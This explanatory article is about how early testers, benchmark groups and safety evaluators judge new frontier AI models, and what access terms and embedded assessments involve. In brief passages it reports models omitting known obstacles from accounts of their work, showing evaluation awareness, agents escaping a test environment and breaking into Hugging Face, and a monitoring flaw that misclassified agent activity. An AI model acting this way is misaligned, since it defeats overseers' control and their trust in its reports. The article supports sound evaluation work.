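# How Early External Testers Judge Whether a New Frontier AI Model Is Real Progress

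## Who tests a model before release, and what they count as progress

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Before releasing one, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually let some outsiders use it. These early external testers include newsletter writers, employees of banks, software firms and governments, and people who maintain tests on which they score every major model. Around launch day, most of what the public learns about a model comes from these testers or from its developer.

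Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, is one of the best-known of these reviewers. He had early access to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. In *Sign of the future*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he called the model "a big deal" for three reasons: it indicated that AI was still improving rapidly, it was "just plain good", and its abilities were nevertheless still jagged.

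The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks that a model does well and tasks that seem no harder but that it fails. GPT-5.5 could turn Mollick's old research files into an academic paper with sound statistics, and could write and illustrate a 101-page roleplaying game. But he found the paper's hypothesis not that interesting and the game's fiction flat, with the same overwrought metaphors and clipped dialogue he had seen in earlier models. He concluded that the frontier is still jagged but has moved a long way out. Because of this unevenness, success on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on a related task. A tester who asks only for software and one who asks only for short stories can disagree about whether the model is any good, even if both report accurately.

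### The parts of a release

Part of the trouble is that "GPT-5.5" refers to several things. Mollick divides AI into models, apps and harnesses, most fully in a February 2026 guide in One Useful Thing. The model is the trained system, which determines how well the AI reasons, writes or codes. The app is the product people use to reach the model, such as the ChatGPT website or the coding program Claude Code. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and lets it carry out multi-step tasks; he compares it to the harness that lets a horse pull a plough. Through the Claude website, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could search the web and write some code. Inside Claude Code, the same model had a virtual computer, a browser and a command line, and could write and test software for hours without help.

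People easily mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models. In the same guide, Mollick judged Google's Gemini model to be as good as its rivals, but Gemini's website could not produce the spreadsheets and slides that ChatGPT and Claude made from a similar request. By July he had dropped Gemini from his recommendations, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributed to Google's lack of an established product for long, independent work. The choice of harness can also have a large effect on test scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model got 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's standard harness and 100% in one adapted to the provider, according to the results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

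A developer saves many versions of a model, or checkpoints, during training, and testers may use a different checkpoint from the one the public gets. The Birchtree blog post *Don't learn the wrong lesson* recounts how Theo Browne, a developer who reviews AI on YouTube as Theo, tested GPT-5 at OpenAI's invitation before its release in August 2025 and loved it. After many users hated the released version, he said it was not the GPT-5 he had used. His complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI swapped the checkpoint. The company could have kept the same one and changed something around it, such as the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation, and an outsider usually can't tell. One product name can also cover several models. Mollick warned in February that ChatGPT users who picked "GPT-5.2" got an automatic mode that often chose one of the weaker models in the family.

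Results also depend on the effort level, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on reasoning before it answers. Willison, who asks new models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, at each level from low to maximum. At low effort, for 9.55 cents, it drew a better pelican than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol drew at any level, but it reliably put the bird's legs on both sides of the frame only at maximum effort. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort would have described a rather different model from someone who tested it only at maximum. Developers tend to publish results from the more favourable settings. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gives the highest score that the model reached on each test at any effort level. OpenAI adds that it ran its models in a research environment or through the programming interface,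 and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

Most of the scores in such a post come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let anyone compare a new model with a baseline, such as an older model, a rival or a group of people. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for instance, tests models on long tasks that they do by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.5 completed 82.7% of the tasks.

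Alongside the launch post, the developer usually publishes a system card, a much longer document that reports its tests of the model's risks and the safeguards it has added. Less flattering results tend to appear there. In the GPT-6.2 card, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, which may change how a model behaves. Developers can also amend a card after launch. OpenAI (2026) was still amending the GPT-6 Astra card almost four weeks after release, and one amendment added results from updated versions of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend.

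### The testers and their questions

Reviewers want to know whether they would use the model themselves. Mollick gives each new model tasks from his own life as an academic and hobbyist, takes no money from AI companies, and did not show OpenAI his GPT-5.5 review in advance. Platformer describes Every, a company of roughly 30 people, as both a publication about AI and a studio that builds software. Its staff try unreleased models on their daily coding, writing and office work and publish the results as "vibe checks". In these informal trials, the user chooses both the tasks and the criteria for judging the answers. Katie Parrott, one of Every's writers, reported that GPT-6 Astra had produced writing, consulting work and designs that the team wanted to keep, but that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps, and that Astra kept adding text and interface elements that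 the task did not need. She cautioned that an attractive first result is not always a finished product. Programmers such as Theo and Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company, also judge models on their own work, much of which is software.

Such reviews are useful because the reviewers test the model on real work and know what good work looks like. But thirty people at a media company have never tried most of the tasks a frontier model is meant for. Because a model can be good at one task and bad at another that seems similar (the "jagged frontier"), the reviewers' experience may not apply to a chemist's or an accountant's work.

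Business customers test a model to decide whether to buy it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank of New York tested GPT-5.5 for some weeks before launch, alongside early versions of models from Anthropic and other rivals. The public usually sees only the sentences that the developer selects for its launch post, not the results of such trials. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, and it quoted a handful of enthusiastic ones. The GPT-6 Astra post has praise from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, from the trading firm Jane Street, and from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Jane Street's quotation refers to gains on internal coding benchmarks and on tests of "trading intuition", neither of which a reader can inspect. Cognition was adding Astra to Devin on launch day, so it had a commercial interest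 in how the model was received. None of this makes the quotations false. They are evidence that some serious customers found the model better for some purpose, but readers can't tell from them how many others did not.

Benchmark organisations want a score that lets them compare models from different developers. The main ones are ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments. Epoch is a research institute that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and computes a capability index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations and publishes a weighted average of the results as its Intelligence Index. These organisations are independent of developers only to a degree. People from both ARC Prize and Epoch appear in OpenAI's post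 for GPT-6 Astra, where Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model "a meaningful step change". He supports this by reporting that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3.

Safety evaluators assess what a model could do if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their users or secretly pursue their own goals. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in the United States are government bodies that do related work. The case for outside evaluation is that developers disclose too little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found the industry opaque in important areas, including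 pre-release testing, and argued that legal protection for third-party evaluators would bring out information beyond what companies publish. The report also concedes that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist. Evaluators' reports therefore rest partly on judgement, as reviewers' do, though they contain more numbers.

### Four claims inside "real progress"

Because testers ask different questions, they may mean different things when they say "this is real progress." The phrase can stand for at least four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

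The most modest claim is that the model beats its predecessor. To support it, a tester needs to run both models on the same tasks, in the same harness and at comparable effort, with enough tasks to rule out luck. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 7.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but by only 0.9 points, 58.6% against 57.7%, on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Chance might explain the smaller gap but is unlikely to explain the larger one. The comparison should also include cost, since a model that does the same work for less money is an improvement too. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and the saving is arguably more important than the higher score.

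A stronger claim is that the gain exceeds the existing trend. If a capability index rises by 12 points a year, a model released four months after its predecessor should score 4 points higher just to keep pace. If it scores only 2 points higher, it has improved on its predecessor but fallen behind the trend. Supporting this claim requires scores for a series of dated models on one common scale, which a reviewer's private tests don't provide. Mollick wrote that gains "appear to be accelerating". His experience of seeing impossible tasks become easy every few months is good evidence that improvement continues, but much weaker evidence that it is speeding up, because he has no unit for comparing one leap with the next.

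When reviewers and customers get excited about a new model, they usually mean that the model and its tools can now do work that no earlier system could. A single task can be good evidence of this if it is a real job, an expert judges the result, and the older model has failed at the same job. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, came close to such a test with GPT-5.5. He gave it a broken app that one of his best engineers had already repaired by rewriting part of the system, and it produced the same kind of rewrite, which GPT-5.4 had failed to do. This is only one case, and the account comes from OpenAI's launch post. Without further testing, such a case also can't show whether the gain came from the model or its tools. For example, OpenAI advertised computer use 1.9 times as fast as before with GPT-6 Astra, but that figure combines the new model with an update to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's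 coding app. Users benefit either way, but measuring the model's own progress would require changing the model while keeping the harness fixed.

Finally, a model may cross a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability that the developer defined in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a High threshold and a more severe Critical one. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Average performance is nearly irrelevant to either condition. The evidence has to come from experts who switch off the safeguards and try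 to get the model to do the most dangerous work it can. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, since better prompts or tools might have worked.

GPT-6 Astra shows how widely these claims can differ. In OpenAI's own table, it scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, only 0.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Yet Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On a test that OpenAI built from software flaws of the preceding three months, the success rate rose from 5.5% for Sol to 39.0% for Astra. Expert-led trials also found that Astra without its safeguards could break into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws. An average over general tasks can easily miss a jump like that, and none of the ten evaluations that OpenAI listed for the index in April tested hacking.

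GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on all nine benchmarks in OpenAI's headline table, including a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI still placed it below Critical.

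## Agreeing the terms of access

Testers who want access to a model before launch must first agree terms with its developer: which version they get, for how long, how much access they have to its internals, what other information they receive about it, and what they may publish. No standard contract exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Each term limits a different conclusion, so a tester with one week and an early version of the model can answer some questions well but others barely at all.

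### Which checkpoint

Access can begin before the developer has finished the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects what companies and evaluators have disclosed about such arrangements. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave its red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) snapshots from different stages of training. The red-teamers started in early March 2024 and were still working in late June, about six weeks after the launch.

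Findings from an early checkpoint may not apply to the released model. If the checkpoint can break into a server, the finished model probably can too, because further training usually adds ability, but the finished model may also succeed where the checkpoint failed. Findings about behaviour are less reliable either way, because a developer can adjust a model's refusals, honesty and tone late in training. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* recalls that evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, wrote that they would need to test the final version of GPT-4, and to fine-tune it themselves (train it further on their own examples), before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities.

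Reviewers face the same problem, as Theo Browne found when he no longer recognised the GPT-5 he had praised. An easy partial remedy is to save their prompts and rerun some of them on launch day at the same effort level. If the answers are consistently worse, something has probably changed. Reviewers won't be able to tell from the rerun whether the checkpoint or its surrounding instructions changed, but they can at least correct the review early.

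### How long testers get

The table lists disclosed access periods from miclchen's collection. The last column converts each into weekdays.

| Model and release date | Tester | Disclosed access | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | 11 to 15 |
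| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release; three weeks of testing | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From 7 days before launch | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
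| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

Miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 research these figures, spot-checked them, and advises readers to check the original sources. Many developers never disclosed an access period, so the list may not represent the industry. It also stops in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing may take up only part of the access period. US CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming".

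The usual yardstick for testing time is 20 business days. It comes from an appendix to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. The appendix treats at least 20 business days as appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Developers don't have to follow the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules only in August 2026. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, has a similar clause, which states that substantially novel systems "often" need that long.

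Neither clause is a strict minimum. The EU wording, "appropriate for most", lets a developer argue that its case is different, although *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sometimes describes the figure as a requirement. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also lists two exemptions in the Code from outside evaluation: the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first could matter a good deal for point releases.

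Still, there is a large gap between the recommended time and the time testers get. UK AISI had 15% of the recommended time for Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had about 30% for GPT-5.5. Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have reached 20 days, and only if METR kept it until release day, which can't be determined from the public record.

A week is long enough to run existing tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of what a model can do, but they usually can't design new tests, build a harness suited to the model, or rerun tests that failed. A short window therefore barely weakens a positive finding. If UK AISI gets a model to do something dangerous on the second day, the model can do it. A negative finding is less reliable, because the testers may have run out of time before they found the right prompt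 or tool.

Apollo Research declined to draw any conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic reported in the system card that Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time". This is neither a pass nor a fail. Declining was probably more useful than giving a hurried positive assessment, which many people would have taken as reassurance.

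Longer access also has drawbacks. It can delay a launch and takes up the developer's staff time. It also makes the checkpoint problem worse, since testers who start 20 business days before release get a version that is about a month old by launch. A developer can offer both a long window and the final checkpoint only by leaving the model unchanged for a month, which a company racing its rivals will be reluctant to do. One compromise is to give testers several weeks with earlier checkpoints, then a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

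### How far inside, and with what information

Most outsiders can only send the model requests and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, though their definition covers more than an ordinary reviewer gets. It can include the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It can also include a "helpful-only" variant, which is not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and permission to switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block such requests and their answers. Without these extras, evaluators can easily mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

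Black-box testers see only a sample of the model's possible answers. If a model gives a dangerous but correct answer 1% of the time, a tester who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, while a determined attacker can keep asking.

Grey-box access lets evaluators read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, so they can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. They can also see some of the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model on their own data. If a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had the skill already and the black-box tests missed it.

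With white-box access, evaluators can inspect and alter all of the model's internal activity, and can choose the mathematical objective when they fine-tune it. For example, they can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluators had piloted this on a closed model, one whose developer keeps its internal parameters private. Developers have reason to hesitate, because output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design, and deeper access might help someone reconstruct part of the model. The paper proposes letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so that the parameters never leave the developer's servers.

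Testers also need information about the model, which Charnock and colleagues divide into training data, deployment, the developer's internal test results, and safeguards. For instance, the instructions that accompany every conversation can show whether a model failed a task or was instructed not to attempt it. Sometimes the developer offers only an assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful but doesn't let METR check those results. Anthropic went further in the review of its 2025 pilot risk report and, according to METR, supplied unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees.

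The paper combines depth, information and time into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the standing instructions and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
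| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The paper matches these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code, but acknowledges that others may read the Code differently. It considers AL2 clearly achievable for today's companies, yet almost every evaluation in the earlier table was too short even for AL1. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter evaluation, since evaluators who can see the model's probabilities need fewer samples. Extra documents help much less when a team has only three days and no time to read them.

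Depth of access matters when the claim is that a model cannot or would not do something. Someone who only wants to know whether a new model writes better reports than the old one can read the reports.

### What testers may publish

Restrictions on publication limit what readers can conclude, even if the testers know more. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR relied on non-public material that included internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the company's models. Readers can't see this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR told readers that the evidence existed, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

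A report is easier to assess when evaluators describe what is missing from it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The terms were tighter when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it redacted. They published on 22 October,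 more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the findings came too late to inform views of that launch.

The companies' worry about trade secrets is at least partly legitimate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing unless evaluators can say publicly which of their conclusions it affects.

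### Embedded assessments

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an interface, without seeing how the developer used them internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that some risks are hard to examine any other way. It cites a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system, where changing one setting made the system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents. METR thought that people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure were unlikely to notice it.

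The paper proposes that embedded evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The paper suggests protecting trade secrets with company-managed devices and a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor.

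The earliest attempts were much smaller. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a post by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

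In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to continuing embedded evaluation, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Reuters reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

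Anthropic's outside evaluators work under quite different terms. The company is developing three tiers of evaluator, and METR is on the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on the lowest, where evaluators have a narrow brief and need approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of on-site work on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which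 a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will help to monitor training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Critics quickly pointed out that the access fell short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards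 for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo did win some protection. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as useful work by credible partners but concluded that the access was "nothing like employee level". That seems right, because evaluators who spend a few months on an agreed question can produce good findings on it but have little chance of coming across a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

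Embedding also doesn't make an evaluator independent. Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

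### The terms for reviewers

Reviewers usually agree to simpler terms. The developer invites them to use the model, often for free, and sets an embargo, a time before which they may not publish anything. The embargo means reviewers don't have to rush out a verdict to beat each other. But it also means the first reviews appear alongside the developer's launch post, before ordinary users have had a chance to contradict either.

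Free use can distort a review in a less obvious way, by hiding the model's price. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, so a reviewer who never sees a bill may not notice that a slightly better answer cost ten times as much. Safety evaluators accept similar help; METR, for example, has disclosed that AI companies gave it computing credits for its research.

The main argument that these terms bias reviews is that the developer chooses whom to invite and then whom to quote. If only one in ten of the nearly 200 early partners for GPT-5.5 had loved the model, OpenAI would still have had about 20 enthusiasts, far more than it needed for a launch post. Sincere quotations could therefore still give a badly wrong overall impression. Reviewers also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never threatens them, because losing early access would mean losing the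 readers that a launch-day review attracts.

Mollick's statements about money and drafts let readers rule out payment and prior approval as explanations for his enthusiasm about GPT-5.5, but he still depended on OpenAI for early access. A reviewer could usefully go further than he did and disclose who paid for the tokens, how many days the test lasted, and whether the developer identified the checkpoint as the final one.

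The main reply is that reviewers depend on their reputations. Anyone with a subscription can try the model within days, and a reviewer who praised a bad one will face criticism. Some evidence supports this. Mollick criticised GPT-5.5's fiction in an otherwise enthusiastic review, and Every found fault with GPT-6 Astra five months after Every's chief executive had appeared in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra got some harsh reviews in November.

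Reputation works best at keeping testers honest when readers can check their claims. It does much less to correct for the developer's choice of testers, because nobody can compare the published reviews with those that uninvited people would have written. It also works slowly. Browne withdrew his praise of GPT-5 only after release, when users could already see the problem. The number of favourable launch-day reviews is therefore weak evidence, even if the reviewers are honest. An invited tester's specific complaint deserves more weight than the same tester's general praise, because the tester had something to lose by publishing it.

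## Choosing the test tasks and the model to compare against

Once testers have access, they have to choose which tasks to give the model and which other models to compare it with. These choices can determine the verdict before anyone reads an answer. If every task is so easy that both the new model and its predecessor succeed, or so hard that both fail, the tester sees no progress. Useful tasks are those whose outcome the tester can't predict, and testers have to keep finding new ones because models keep improving.

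### Work the tester already knows

The tester's own finished work is an obvious source of test tasks. A lawyer who has already found the dangerous clause in a contract can easily check whether the model finds it too. Willison (2026), in *27 posts tagged “ethan-mollick”*, quotes Mollick's remark from December 2024 that AI is often most useful where people are "already expert enough to spot its mistakes". Testers need that expertise too. Mollick could tell that the hypothesis in GPT-5.5's paper was dull only because he knew the field.

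In the same month, Mollick urged companies to assign people, including non-technical staff, to test each important new model on their own internal benchmarks. Such benchmarks measure what matters to the company, whether the model helps with its work.

Choosing tasks from memory is risky because people remember the strange and difficult cases and forget the routine ones that fill most of the week. Taking every tenth file from last year's folder is safer. The set stops being informative when the tester would happily accept both models' answers to nearly every task. The new model may still be better, but the tester can no longer tell and can compare only speed and price.

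### The impossibility list

In *Gradually, then Suddenly* (One Useful Thing, July 2024), Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI can't do today but almost can, and to retry them whenever a model changes. His example was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery.

The list is based on the idea that small improvements matter most when they make a model usable. Early in 2024, Mollick asked GPT-4 to do jobs like copying the data out of a chart in an old PDF, and it struggled. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later did the job almost flawlessly. A benchmark might have recorded this improvement as a few extra points, but it convinced him to use AI for such work from then on.

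Another of his examples is weaker. He gave three leading models the passage in *Hamlet* where Gertrude lists the flowers around the drowned Ophelia, and asked what "other name" it referred to. He meant the obscene name that Gertrude alludes to but doesn't say, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood this. But the passage also gives "dead men's fingers" as another name for the same flower, so a model that gave that answer had arguably read the question correctly. A good item for the list has an answer the tester could defend to a sceptic.

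A list of tasks the old model failed can also make a new model look better than it is, because some of those failures may be due to chance. Suppose the old model can pass each of ten tasks 30% of the time, but fails all ten when a tester tries each once. If the tester ran the same model again, it would pass about three. A new model that is no better would also pass about three, and a tester who ran only the new model would count those as breakthroughs. Testers can avoid this mistake by running the old model again several times alongside the new one before calling any task impossible for the old model.

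A list of tasks the old model failed can only reveal gains. It won't show whether the new model has become worse at something its predecessor did well, such as writing a short, clear email. Testers therefore also need some tasks that the old model already handles. Once models reliably pass a task on the failure list, testers can move it to this second group.

### Prompts repeated at every release

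Some testers give every new model the same request. Much of the appeal is that readers can look through the series of answers themselves.

Mollick used one such request in his GPT-5.5 review for One Useful Thing, partly because arithmetic and counting letters had become too easy for models to show the difference between generations. He asked for a beautiful 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD, with some control for the user. The models he tested ranged from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from a year earlier, through Kimi K2.6, then the best model with openly available parameters, to GPT-5.5 Pro. Only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved, while the others replaced old buildings with new ones. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

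The request is well chosen because it leaves a lot open. A model has to decide what a harbour town is, what makes one grow, and what a user would want to control, and then write a working program. But this also makes the result hard to score, and "only one model really modelled a town" is one observation about one prompt. The 13 minutes saved might partly reflect how busy OpenAI's servers were. Mollick published every answer in a gallery, so readers can disagree with him. He later called the prompt a "fun, oddly useful AI benchmark" in a post that included a gallery of 20 models, according to PulseAugur's summary.

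Mollick's older test asks for a picture of an otter on a plane using wifi. By June 2025 he had three years of results, which he published in a post, *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*. By April 2026 the plain version was too easy to be very informative, so he made it harder. OpenAI's new image model drew an otter scientist presenting the test, the first page of an academic paper about it with legible text, and a gallery of otters in the styles of Klimt, Rothko and others, each with a readable label. These pictures are evidence about the image model, not about GPT-5.5 itself, which calls that model as a tool. The new results also can't be compared with the earlier ones unless the tester gives the harder prompt to the older models too.

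Willison asks models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that can only write text can still draw one. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) arranges GPT-6 Astra's drawings by effort level, beside those of three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Even the best Sol pelican, which he thought was still plainly "a bunch of abstract shapes", lost to Astra's low-effort one. Astra cost roughly twice as much per token as Sol but used far fewer tokens, which narrowed the difference in price per drawing. A grid like this is much more useful than one picture per model, because it shows whether the new model wins at every setting or only at the most expensive one.

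Every developer probably knows by now about the test that asks a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle as an SVG. Willison spotted a pelican in OpenAI's own video introducing Astra to developers. When he tested Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, the model's reasoning began with a description of the request as "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test", so he also asked for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars (Willison, 2026, *llm-release*).

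Testers can check whether a developer has trained for a known task by trying variations of it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a developer who trained for his test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, would get caught because he would try other creatures on other vehicles and find the results notably worse. Castillo (2026) tested this systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* He combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, and another AI model scored the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. After he adjusted for difficulty, no developer's model drew pelicans on bicycles significantly better than its other drawings predicted.

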